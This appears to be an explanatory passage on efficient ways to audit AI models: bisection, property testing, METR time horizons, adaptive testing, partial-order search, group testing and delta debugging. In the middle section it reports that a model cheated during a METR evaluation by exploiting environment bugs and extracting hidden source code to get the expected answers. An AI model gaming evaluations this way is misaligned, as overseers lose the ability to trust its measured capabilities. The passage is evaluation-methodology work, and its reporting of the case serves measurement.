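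The plan that allows only two failing checks happens to do better here than bisection. Versions 45, 89, 132 and 174 pass, and version 215 fails. The plan then scans from version 175 and reaches version 200 at the 31st check. Its jumps are never longer than 45 versions, so a block of 45 or more failures cannot fit between two checks. Bisection is fast because it skips most of the list, but each skip relies on the order being right.

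### Testing whether the order holds

Confirming that a list is perfectly monotone takes almost as many checks as mapping it without assuming any order. If every check so far has passed, any unchecked version except the last could still be a failure followed by a pass, so the auditor must check at least 1,023 of the 1,024 versions.

Computer scientists therefore study an easier task, called property testing. The tester has to accept a monotone list and reject, with high probability, any list far from monotone. "Far" means that at least a fraction ε of the results would have to change to make the list monotone. In the example, changing the 61 early failures into passes would make the list monotone, so it is about 6% away.

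For pass-or-fail results on a single list, random checks are enough, and the number needed does not grow with the list. Suppose a list needs d changes to become monotone, with d an even number. Take its earliest d/2 failures. At least d/2 passes must come after them, since otherwise changing those failures and the later passes would repair the list in fewer than d changes. Any failure from the early group and any pass from the late group prove that the order is broken. Each random check has at least an ε/2 chance of landing in the early group and the same chance of landing in the late one. About 7.4/ε checks bring the chance of missing each group down to at most 2.5%, so the tester hits both with at least 95% probability. For ε = 5%, that means 146 checks, whether the list has 1,024 versions or a million.

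A list can pass the test with some results out of order. With ε at 5%, about 50 of the 1,024 results could be out of order without the tester being guaranteed to notice. The auditor can then say that the threshold describes most of the list, but cannot rule out failures in earlier versions.

If a check returns a score on a long scale and the auditor wants to test whether scores fall steadily, the number of checks needed grows with the number of values in the list. Belovs (2018), in *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line*, shows that for n values it grows in proportion to (1/ε) × log(εn), even if the tester adapts to earlier answers. Turning scores into passes and fails at a fixed cut-off avoids this growth but ignores every reversal that stays on one side of the cut-off. The task also gets harder when a pass or fail depends on n separate yes-or-no features. Belovs and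 Blais (2015), in *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity*, prove that every tester then needs at least roughly n^(1/4) checks.

### Ranking tasks by human time

Training versions have an undisputed order in time, but an auditor who wants to bisect test items must first rank them by difficulty. The best-known ranking of AI tasks, from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is based on how long a human expert needs to complete each task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed experts on software and research tasks and defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes.

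METR (2026) has since enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228. If a model passed every task up to some length and failed every longer one, eight checks would find the boundary. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a METR evaluation instead runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and usually takes at least one to two weeks.

GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. If a bisecting auditor tested one two-hour task, the result would depend largely on which task they picked, and they would then discard half the list based on that result.

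METR instead fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. With the logarithm of length as the measure of difficulty, the curve is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. For a made-up model with h = 2 hours and β = 1, the curve predicts 80% success on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. As β grows, the curve approaches a sudden drop at h, and bisection would work again. Because the fit uses every result, one oddly easy or oddly hard task shifts the estimate only a little.

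The fit needs tasks on both sides of the horizon, and long tasks are scarce. The enlarged collection contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR could put only a loose upper limit on the model's ability. The estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

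With so few long tasks, a handful of disputed results can decide the answer. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

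| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

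On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are far longer than those in the original collection, as well as more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The new tasks address the shortage of long tasks, but they do not by themselves make human time a better predictor of which tasks a model will fail.

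### How dependable the ranking is

OpenAI's figures for its own research work suggest that a task's length only weakly predicts whether a model will complete it. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Longer tasks were harder on average, as the ranking requires, but success varied far more with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

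An auditor could easily miss such a small gap between the two lengths. If the true rates were 46% and 35%, a standard comparison would need about 310 tasks of each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A search that chooses its direction based on one task at each length would often go the wrong way.

Different domains also have different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use because the original tasks covered only software and research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the headline horizons greatly overstate what models can do on real research work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, and says that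 benchmarks tend to include tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. His objection is to applying the horizon to other work, and it does not affect the finding that longer tasks are plainly harder on average within METR's own collection.

An auditor can therefore use the time a person needs for each task to choose which tasks to try first, much as a language model's guesses about difficulty helped Asgari and colleagues find failing software repairs. But passing a longer task does not justify marking a shorter one as passed. For many safety requirements, human time does not provide even a loose ranking, since it has no obvious connection with whether a model will refuse to help with a crime.

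### Adaptive testing

Examiners of human students face the same problem, because a student who solves a hard question may still slip on an easy one. Item response theory, which grew out of educational testing, handles this by giving each item a curve instead of a fixed place in a strict order. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ passes an item is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

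where b is the item's difficulty and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. METR's curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. The main difference is the origin of the difficulties. In item response theory, examiners estimate them from the results of many earlier test-takers, which for an AI audit means the results of many other models on the same items.

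An adaptive test uses these curves to choose each question:

1. Start with a rough estimate of the model's ability.
2. Among the unused items, check the one that gives the most information at that estimate.
3. Update the estimate and repeat until its margin of error is small enough.

The information from one check is a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the model's chance of passing it. This is largest at p = 1/2, so among items with equal discrimination, the test picks the one whose result is hardest to predict. An item the model has a 95% chance of passing gives about a fifth as much information as one it has a 50% chance of passing. Bisection follows the same logic by checking the version that splits the candidates evenly.

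However, the test needs many more checks than bisection. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. If every item has a = 1 and the test always finds an item with p = 1/2, then m checks give a standard error of about 2/√m. Reaching 0.3 takes 45 checks, and an error of that size would turn a 50% chance of passing into 57%. Halving the standard error to 0.15 takes 178 checks, whereas bisection halves its remaining range with a single check. With sharper items (a = 2), reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes only 12 checks. As a grows, each curve approaches a sudden step, and the items approach the strict order that bisection needs.

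Several recent papers apply this theory to language models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) proposes it as an alternative to giving every model the same fixed benchmark, and *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to make medical benchmarks cheaper. Other papers extend the theory beyond right-or-wrong answers. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) works with continuous scores, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines right-or-wrong responses with probabilities.

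The savings depend on accurate item curves. An adaptive test prefers items with high discrimination, so it tends to pick those whose discrimination the examiners overestimated by chance, which makes its margin of error look too small. Curves estimated from last year's models may also be wrong for a model trained in a new way. Some items are faulty. An item that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones has negative discrimination, and one likely cause is a mistake in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the theory to the benchmarks themselves.

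The model above also describes each test-taker with a single number. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time on one kind of work and 25% on another, and a single number would describe them poorly unless the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of work were the same for every model. Some versions of the theory include several abilities, but estimating each added ability takes more checks.

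Even a precise ability estimate does not show which items the model will fail. Suppose 100 easy items have a = 1 and difficulty three units below the model's ability. On the curve, the model has about a 5% chance of failing each one, so the auditor should expect about five failures but still has to check the items to find them.

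## Searching items ordered in several ways at once

To rank test items on a single scale, an auditor has to decide which of any two is harder for the model, and some pairs have no good answer. For example, one prompt may be a simple question buried in 4,000 words, while another is a one-line request for a difficult proof. The auditor can avoid the decision by ranking prompts separately by length and by difficulty of the task. One prompt then ranks above another only if it is at least as long and its task is at least as difficult.

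The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs of items, such as the long simple prompt and the short difficult one, cannot be compared. Failures are monotone on a partial order if every item that ranks above a failing item also fails. As with a single ranking, the counts below depend on the assumption that the model's failures are monotone.

### Passing sets

When failures are monotone, any item that ranks below a passing item also passes. The passing items therefore form what mathematicians call an order ideal.

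An audit might have four prompts, one short and simple, one short and difficult, one long and simple, and one long and difficult. If they could fail in any combination, 16 patterns of passes and failures would be possible. Only six are possible if failures are monotone, meaning that making a prompt longer or more difficult never turns a failure into a pass. Either no prompt passes, only the short simple prompt passes, that prompt passes along with the short difficult one, the long simple one or both, or all four pass.

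To map the failures, the auditor must identify which of M possible passing sets is the real one. The information bound is log2 M checks, rounded up. For the four prompts, M is 6 and log2 6 is about 2.6, so the auditor needs at least three checks. Three are enough if the auditor starts with the long simple prompt. If it passes, the short simple prompt passes too, and the two difficult prompts remain. If it fails, the long difficult prompt fails too, and the two short prompts remain. In either case, two more checks settle the remaining pair.

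### The Linial–Saks theorem

The information bound can be far below the number of checks needed, as it was for locating one failure among eight items. Linial and Saks (1985), in *Every Poset Has a Central Element*, proved that with monotone failures the gap is never more than a constant factor, whatever the partial order. ("Poset" is short for partially ordered set.)

They proved that every finite partial order has at least one item whose share of the passing sets, meaning the fraction that contain it, is between δ and 1 − δ, where δ = (3 − log2 5)/4, or about 17%. Checking such a central item therefore leaves at most 83% of the passing sets, whatever the result. The items still in doubt form a smaller partial order that also has a central item, so the auditor can repeat the step. An ideal check would halve the number of passing sets. If each check leaves 83%, halving the number takes about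 3.73 checks, so the whole search takes at most about 3.73 × log2 M checks.

These shares give every passing set equal weight and don't estimate how likely the model is to pass an item. The guarantee holds even in the worst case.

The proof involves finding items whose results are often surprising. An item is likely if it belongs to more than half of the passing sets, and unlikely otherwise. A surprise in a given passing set is a likely item that fails or an unlikely item that passes. No item is a surprise in more than half of the passing sets, so any item that is a surprise in at least 17% of them is central.

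A counting argument shows why such items exist. Linial and Saks credit a simple version, which gives 10% instead of 17%, to the mathematician Noga Alon. Suppose there are ten lower items and ten upper ones, and each item is comparable with at least one in the other group. The lower items are then likely to pass and the upper ones likely to fail, and an item that does the opposite is a surprise. If all the upper items fail, the lower ones can pass or fail in any of 1,024 combinations, with an average of five surprises. At most 21 passing sets have fewer than two surprises, because only one can have none and only 20 can have exactly one. The average over all passing sets is therefore at least two surprises among 20 items, so some item is a surprise in at least 10% of those sets.

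A more careful calculation raises this to 17%. With more than two levels, the plain average can fall below 17%. Linial and Saks then consider only the highest likely items and the lowest unlikely ones, and prove that some weighting of these items brings the average up to 17%.

The theorem can't be improved much. James Shearer found partial orders in which no item has a share between 19.7% and 80.3%. Even if every partial order had an item in that range, the same reasoning would reduce the factor only from 3.73 to about 3.16.

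### Why central items can be hard to find

The theorem guarantees that a central item exists but doesn't identify it. The direct way to find one is to count the passing sets that contain each item, and the number of passing sets can be huge. Triantaphyllou, Torvik and Lu (1998), in *Inference of Monotone Boolean Functions*, list the totals for combinations of on/off conditions. Three conditions have 20 passing sets, five have 7,581, and eight have about 5.6 × 10^22. Eight conditions make only 256 combinations, but the 1991 calculation of their total took 200 hours on a Cray-2 supercomputer processor.

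Symmetry sometimes identifies the first central item without counting. With ten on/off conditions, every combination with exactly five switched on belongs to exactly half of the passing sets. But the remaining items lose that symmetry after a few results.

A fast way to find central items without counting the passing sets would be surprising. *Searching, sorting and randomised algorithms for central elements and ideal counting* (Dubhashi, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 1993) showed how to turn a randomised method for finding central items into one for estimating the number of passing sets. A fast general method for finding central items would therefore give a fast general method for estimating that number.

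In a related problem, the searcher looks for one marked item, and each query reveals whether that item ranks below the queried one. Carmo, Donadelli and colleagues report in *Searching in Random Partially Ordered Sets* that finding the best plan for this problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Montanaro (2018), in *Quantum search of partially ordered sets*, distinguishes this problem from the one Linial and Saks studied, so the hardness result does not directly apply to an auditor mapping monotone failures.

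Choosing the checks is the hard part. When one agent task costs $12.50, it may be worth doing some extra computing to save a few checks. For grids and on/off conditions, simple rules can choose the checks without any counting.

### The staircase walk

Suppose the 1,024 prompts form a grid, one for each combination of 32 lengths and 32 levels of difficulty. The boundary between passes and failures is a staircase that has 32 steps across the grid and 32 down. Those steps can come in any order, so there are C(64, 32), or about 1.8 × 10^18, possible passing sets, which gives an information bound of 61 checks.

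The auditor can follow the boundary with a staircase walk, starting from the longest prompt at the lowest difficulty. If a prompt passes, every shorter prompt of the same difficulty also passes, so the auditor moves up one difficulty level. If it fails, every more difficult prompt of the same length also fails, so the auditor moves to the next shorter length. Cheng, Sun and Yin describe the same procedure in *Searching Monotone Multi-dimensional Arrays* for tables of numbers that increase along every row and column, with each check replaced by a comparison with a target number.

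Here is the walk on a 4 by 4 grid, for a model that passes at every length at difficulty 1, up to length 3 at difficulty 2, only at length 1 at difficulty 3, and never at difficulty 4:

| Check | Length | Difficulty | Result | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | pass | Difficulty 1 passes at every length |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | fail | Length 4 fails from difficulty 2 up |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | pass | Difficulty 2 passes up to length 3 |
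| 4 | 3 | 3 | fail | Length 3 fails from difficulty 3 up |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | fail | Length 2 fails from difficulty 3 up |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | pass | Difficulty 3 passes at length 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | fail | Difficulty 4 fails at every length |

Each check removes a row or a column from the grid, except that checking the last remaining prompt removes both. A grid with m rows and n columns therefore takes at most m + n − 1 checks, which is 63 for the 32 by 32 grid.

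No plan can guarantee finishing in fewer than 63 checks, even though the information bound is 61. Brodal (2026), in *Algorithm Exercises Skyline and Young Tableau*, proves this with an adversary argument. With lengths and difficulties each numbered from 1 to 32, the adversary answers "pass" if a prompt's two numbers add up to 33 or less and "fail" otherwise. The sum is 33 for 32 prompts and 34 for another 31. Changing the result of any one of these 63 prompts would still leave a valid passing set, so the auditor has to check them all.

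The walk does badly on a long, narrow grid. Suppose the 1,024 prompts have four levels of difficulty and 256 lengths. The starting prompt belongs to only 4 in every 260 passing sets, so checking it usually rules out very little, and the walk can take 259 checks. Bisecting each level of difficulty separately takes nine checks a level, or 36 for all four, against an information bound of 28. For a grid with m rows and n columns, where m is the smaller number, Brodal gives a plan whose count grows in proportion to m(1 + log2(n/m)) and proves that no plan's worst-case count can grow more slowly.

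Whatever the plan, the auditor must check every passing prompt that has only failures above it and every failing prompt that has only passes below it, because any of these results could change without contradicting the others. The 4 by 4 example has six such prompts. The walk checked all six and one more, at length 3 and difficulty 3, whose failure also follows from check 5. Brodal describes another plan, in which the number of checks grows in proportion to k(1 + log2(n/k)), where k is the number of steps in the boundary, so a boundary with a few long steps takes few checks to map.

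### Ten on/off conditions

Conditions that an auditor can switch on or off produce a different partial order. A basic task might come with or without a long document, a role-play framing, a claim of urgency, access to a web browser and six other conditions. Ten conditions make 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. One combination ranks above another if it includes all of the other's conditions and at least one more. Failures are monotone if adding a condition never turns a failure into a pass.

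Hansel's theorem gives the exact worst-case count for mapping these failures. With ⌊n/2⌋ meaning n/2 rounded down, n conditions need

C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1)

checks. For ten conditions this is 252 + 210 = 462. Gerbner, Imolay and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of a Monotone Boolean Function with k “Reasons”*, credit the proof that no adaptive plan can do better to Korobkov and the plan that achieves the count to Hansel. They also note that a fixed plan gains nothing from monotonicity and must check every combination.

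The lower bound uses the same kind of opponent as the grid. The opponent answers "pass" when five or fewer conditions are on and "fail" when six or more are on. Any one of the 252 combinations of five conditions, or of the 210 combinations of six, could have the opposite result without breaking monotonicity, so the auditor has to check all 462.

Hansel's plan divides the combinations into chains, which are sequences where each combination adds one condition to the one before. Triantaphyllou and colleagues work through the division for three conditions. If the conditions are a role-play framing (R), a long document (L) and a web browser (W), the chains are:

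- nothing, W, LW, RLW
- R, RW
- L, RL

The auditor starts with the short chains, using four checks to settle R, RW, L and RL. Those results leave at most two items undecided in the long chain. If L passes, the task with nothing added also passes; if L fails, LW fails. If RW passes, W passes; if RW fails, RLW fails. The auditor then needs at most two more checks, for a total of at most six instead of eight.

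The same thing happens with any number of conditions, and Aslanyan and Sahakyan (2017) explain why in *The splitting technique in monotone recognition*. In any three neighbouring combinations in a chain, the third has two more conditions than the first. Adding those two conditions in the opposite order gives a different middle combination, which lies in a shorter chain, so the auditor already knows its result. If it passed, the first of the three also passes, and if it failed, the third also fails. At least one of any three neighbours is therefore known, which leaves at most two unknown results in each chain when the auditor reaches it.

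Ten conditions give 252 chains. Of these, 42 contain a single combination and need at most one check each, and the other 210 need at most two each, for a total of at most 462 checks. Bisecting each chain without using results from the others could take 592.

### Four arrangements of 1,024 items

The table compares the worst-case number of checks needed to map monotone failures. It also gives the number of comparable pairs. Monotonicity assumes that in each of these pairs, the higher item fails if the lower one does, so the auditor assumes more when there are more pairs.

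| Arrangement | Comparable pairs | Information bound | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 523,776 | 11 | 11 |
| 32 by 32 grid | 277,760 | 61 | 63 |
| Ten on/off conditions | 58,025 | about 263 | 462 |
| No order | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The bound for the ten conditions comes from Aleksej Korshunov's approximate formula for the number of passing sets, as given by Triantaphyllou and colleagues. The 462 checks are about 1.8 times the bound, within the factor of 3.73 that Linial and Saks guarantee. If the items have no order, any set of them can be a passing set, so the bound equals the number of items.

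At $1.43 a task, mapping the grid would cost about $90, compared with $16 for a single ranking. Mapping the ten conditions would cost about $661. For an extra $74, an auditor who is unsure whether length or difficulty matters more can keep both rankings, without having to assume anything about 246,016 of the pairs that a single ranking compares.

The number of checks rises quickly as rankings are added. According to Cheng and colleagues, Linial and Saks found in a companion paper, *Searching ordered structures* (1985), that with d rankings of n levels each, the number of checks grows in proportion to n^(d−1), while the number of items is n^d. A grid of 1,000 items with three rankings of ten levels needs at least 150 checks. A grid of 1,024 items with five rankings of four levels needs between 310 and 465, according to formulas that Aslanyan and Sahakyan give. That range includes the 462 checks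 needed for ten on/off conditions.

### Detecting and locating with ten conditions

As with a single ranking, the auditor can detect a failure with one check of the hardest item, which here is the combination with all ten conditions switched on.

If it fails, the auditor can look for a minimal failing combination, which is one that passes as soon as any of its conditions is switched off. Such a combination is useful to a developer because it contains nothing irrelevant to the failure. A one-at-a-time reduction finds one in ten more checks:

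1. Start with all ten conditions on.
2. Switch off one condition and check the result.
3. If the model still fails, leave that condition off. If it passes, switch the condition back on.
4. Do the same for each of the other conditions.

Suppose the model fails whenever conditions 3 and 7 are both on. Switching off conditions 1 and 2 changes nothing, so they stay off. Switching off condition 3 makes the model pass, so it goes back on. The same happens with condition 7, and the search ends with only those two on. If failures are monotone, this result is minimal, because a condition that was necessary for the failure when more of the others were on is still necessary when fewer are. Delta debugging, a method from software testing, can save checks by switching off several conditions at once.

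The reduction finds only one minimal failing combination, and there may be others. Gerbner and colleagues use the reduction as part of a method for finding them all. Any other minimal failing combination must lack condition 3 or condition 7, since otherwise it would contain the first one. The auditor therefore checks all the conditions except 3, then all the conditions except 7. If both checks pass, there are no other minimal failing combinations, and the auditor knows the result for all 1,024 combinations from 13 checks.

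If the model fails one of these checks, the auditor runs another reduction inside that combination. Suppose the model also fails whenever conditions 1 and 2 are both on. Finding both pairs and confirming that there is no third cause then takes 25 checks. The worst case, 462 checks, occurs when the model passes with any five conditions on but fails with any six, which gives 210 minimal failing combinations. An auditor who expects failures to have only a few causes can therefore start with reductions and hope to need far fewer checks.

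### When one condition masks another

All these savings depend on complications never cancelling each other out. Suppose a role-play framing makes a model reveal confidential data, but adding a long document distracts it from the role-play, so it answers safely. The check with all ten conditions on includes the long document, so the model may pass, and the auditor would wrongly report that no combination fails.

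If the check with every condition on does fail, the reduction still ends with a combination that the auditor has seen fail, but that combination may include unnecessary conditions. The auditor may have kept a condition only because another one, later switched off, was masking the failure. Switching off each remaining condition once more, one at a time, shows whether any of them can be removed on its own.

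Masking is easy to handle when a condition always works in the same direction. If a long document only prevents failures, the auditor can treat its absence as the complication. The first check then turns on the other nine conditions and leaves out the long document, and the audit needs the same number of checks as before.

No such relabelling works if a long document causes failures in some combinations and masks them in others. The auditor then cannot rely on any result inferred from another combination, and again needs 1,024 checks to be certain. As on a single list, spot checks can show whether the inferences are often wrong. If 28 of the 562 results that the auditor inferred under Hansel's plan are wrong, 56 random checks among those 562 have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

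## Testing many items with one check

A ranking reduces the number of checks needed because the auditor can infer some results from others. Pooled checks also reduce the number, even when the items have no order. A pooled check tests a group of items together, like the group tests of the eight program changes, and fails if any item in the group fails.

### Dorfman's blood tests

Group testing began in 1943, when the United States was screening large numbers of conscripts for syphilis. The disease was rare, so nearly every blood test came back negative. Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture, as Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) describe in *Group Testing*. If the result is negative, none of the men has syphilis. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately.

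Suppose ten of 1,024 items fail and the auditor uses pools of ten, which makes 103 pools. In the worst case, the ten failures sit in ten different pools, and the auditor has to check the 100 items in those pools one by one, for a total of 203 checks.

A model audit can pool items in several ways. A judge can read 32 outputs and give a single answer on whether any of them breaks the requirement. If a long prompt triggers a failure, an auditor can remove half of the prompt's parts, rerun the model, and see whether the failure remains. A developer tracing a fault to its source in the training data can retrain the model on half of the examples.

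Pooling saves little when the items are separate outputs, because the model still has to produce all 1,024 of them and the judge still has to read them all. Dorfman's plan adds reading, since the judge reads up to 100 of the outputs a second time. Pooling saves the judge work only if each check requires a lot of fixed work, such as a language model processing a long set of instructions every time. When the items are parts of one prompt, pooling does save work, because a single run tests hundreds of parts together.

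### The fewest pooled checks that can work

If d of N items fail, there are C(N, d) possible sets of failures. By the information bound, an auditor needs at least log2 C(N, d) checks to identify the right set. For one failure among 1,024 items, the minimum is log2 1,024, or 10 checks. For ten failures among the same 1,024 items, there are about 3.3 × 10^23 possible sets and the bound is 78.1, so the auditor needs at least 79 checks.

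Random sampling needed far fewer checks once the auditor accepted a small chance of missing every failure, but accepting a small chance of error here saves almost no checks. According to Aldridge and colleagues, if all sets of d failures among N items are equally likely, the chance of naming the right set with T checks is at most 2^T/C(N, d). With 70 checks, an auditor looking for ten failures succeeds at most 0.4% of the time.

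### Binary splitting

Binary splitting comes close to the bound by bisecting the pools:

1. Check all the items together. If they pass, stop.
2. If they fail, check half of them.
3. If that half fails, keep it. If it passes, keep the other half, which must contain a failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one item is left. That item fails.
5. Set it aside and start again with all the other items.

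Among 1,024 items, each failure takes at most 11 checks to find. Ten failures take at most 110, and one last check confirms that there are no more. The total is at most 111 checks, 32 more than the bound of 79.

Most of the excess comes from the early rounds. While many failures remain, a check of the whole list is almost certain to fail, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it. The auditor can do better by dividing the list into ten groups of 102 or 103 items and searching each group separately. Each failure then takes at most eight checks to find, and each group needs one final check, for a total of at most 90.

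Frank Hwang improved on this in 1972. His version uses groups whose sizes are powers of two, drops every item that has appeared in a passing pool, and recalculates the group size as the search goes on. For at most ten failures among 1,024 items, it starts with a group of 64 and needs at most 84 checks, five above the bound. With d failures, where d is at least two, it never exceeds the bound by more than d − 1 checks.

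### Choosing the pools in advance

Binary splitting makes the auditor wait for each result. Dorfman's plan needs only two rounds, which is one reason laboratories preferred it for slow Covid-19 tests.

If the auditor knows that exactly one of 1,024 items fails, a single round of ten checks is enough to find it. The auditor numbers the items from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number with ten binary digits. The first pool contains every item whose first digit is 1, the second pool every item whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing 1 for each pool that fails and 0 for each that passes, in order, gives the number of the failing item. But if items 1 and 2 both fail, the result is 3, and the auditor wrongly concludes that item 3 fails.

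Finding up to ten failures in one round takes many more checks. One design, of a type Kautz and Singleton introduced, divides the 1,024 items into 32 pools of 32 in 11 different ways, so that each item belongs to 11 pools and no two items share more than one. Ten failures can make at most ten of a passing item's pools fail, so at least one of its pools passes. An item therefore fails exactly when all 11 of its pools fail. If there are more than ten failures, all of a passing item's pools can fail, and then the auditor cannot tell whether the item passes.

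| Plan for up to ten failures among 1,024 items | Checks, at most | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One item per check | 1,024 | 1 |
| Eleven divisions into 32 pools | 352 | 1 |
| Dorfman's plan with pools of ten | 203 | 2 |
| Binary splitting of the whole list | 111 | up to 111 |
| Binary splitting in ten groups | 90 | fewer, if the groups run side by side |
| Hwang's version | 84 | up to 84 |
| Information bound | 79 | |

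### When failures are too common

Pooling saves checks when most pools pass. When failures are common, most pools fail and the auditor has to check their members anyway. A pool of two shows how common failures can be before pooling stops helping. Suppose each item fails with probability p, independently of the others, and let q = 1 − p.

The pool passes with probability q², and one check is enough. If the pool fails, the auditor checks the first item alone. If that item passes, the second must be the failure, which makes two checks. This happens with probability qp. If the first item fails, the second needs its own check, which makes three. The average is

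q² + 2qp + 3p = 3 − q − q².

Checking the two items separately takes two checks, so pooling them lowers the average only if p is below (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%. Peter Ungar proved in 1960 that above this rate, no pooling plan of any pool size needs fewer checks on average than checking each item separately. Aldridge and colleagues report a proof that pooling cannot lower the guaranteed maximum number of checks once 36.9% of the items fail, and a conjecture that the true limit is one third.

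Capable agents can fail so often that checking outputs in pairs takes more checks than checking each one separately. In the software repairs that Asgari and colleagues studied, 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks failed, and pairing the outputs would cut the number of checks by about 13%. Among the tasks judged hardest, 53.0% failed, and pairing would add about 15%.

### Delta debugging

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, set out the steps of delta debugging, which shortens a long failing input. The method treats the input as a list of pieces, such as lines or characters:

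1. Cut the input into two parts and test each part alone. If one fails, keep only that part and start again.
2. If neither fails, cut the input into four parts. Test each part alone, then test the input with each part left out. Whenever the input still fails without a part, discard that part.
3. Continue with smaller and smaller parts. Stop when removing any single piece makes the failure disappear.

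When one half passes, binary splitting assumes that the other half fails. Delta debugging tests both halves, because the failure may need pieces from each. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the paper, gives an example with eight pieces. The method takes five tests if piece 7 alone causes the failure, and 19 if the failure needs pieces 1, 7 and 8 together.

In the best case, one piece causes the failure and every part containing it fails. The method then takes at most 2 log2 n tests for n pieces, or 20 for 1,024. In the worst case, it takes n² + 3n tests, or more than a million for 1,024 pieces. This happens when tests of larger parts give no clear result and the method must discard the pieces one at a time, trying all the wrong ones first.

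Real cases have fallen between these limits. The Mozilla web browser crashed after a user carried out 95 actions to print a page. Delta debugging reduced the 95 actions to three in 82 tests, and the page's 896 lines of code to one line in 57 tests. Another program, FLEX, crashed on a million random characters. The first 494 tests cut the input to 2,122 characters, and removing one more character took over 10,000 further tests.

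Unless failures are monotone, removing two pieces at once from the final input might still leave a failing one.

Later versions use more knowledge about the input. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) describes two that follow the input's grammar, HDD and Perses, and a third, ProbDD, that estimates which pieces the final result will need. Adapting these methods to each new format takes time and expertise, so the paper proposes having a language model write the reduction program.

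Researchers have also begun to apply delta debugging to prompts:

- *DDOR* (2026) looks for the words that make a model refuse a harmless request. In its example, the request concerns a misleading email for a security training exercise, and the method isolates a phrase about creating "misleading and convincing hoaxes".
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortens prompts that contain worked examples for the model to imitate.
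- *SkillReducer* (2026) shortens the descriptions that help an agent decide which of its skills to use. A shorter description is acceptable if the agent still picks the right skill.

All three shorten text that goes into a model. Shortening an agent's run is harder, because removing an early step can change everything the agent does afterwards. Each test also requires another run. Claude 5 cost $12.50 a task on Commit0, and at that price the 139 tests in the Mozilla case would cost about $1,740.

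### Covering arrays

Delta debugging must start from a failing input, and switching on all ten conditions may not produce one if some mask others. A covering array avoids this problem, but it relies on each failure depending on only a few conditions.

Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, define the array as a table of zeros and ones. In an array of strength t, any t columns contain every possible sequence of t zeros and ones in at least one row. Each column stands for a condition and each row for a test. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings: both on, both off, or only one of them on. That makes 180 pairs of settings, and these six tests cover them all:

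| Test | Conditions switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

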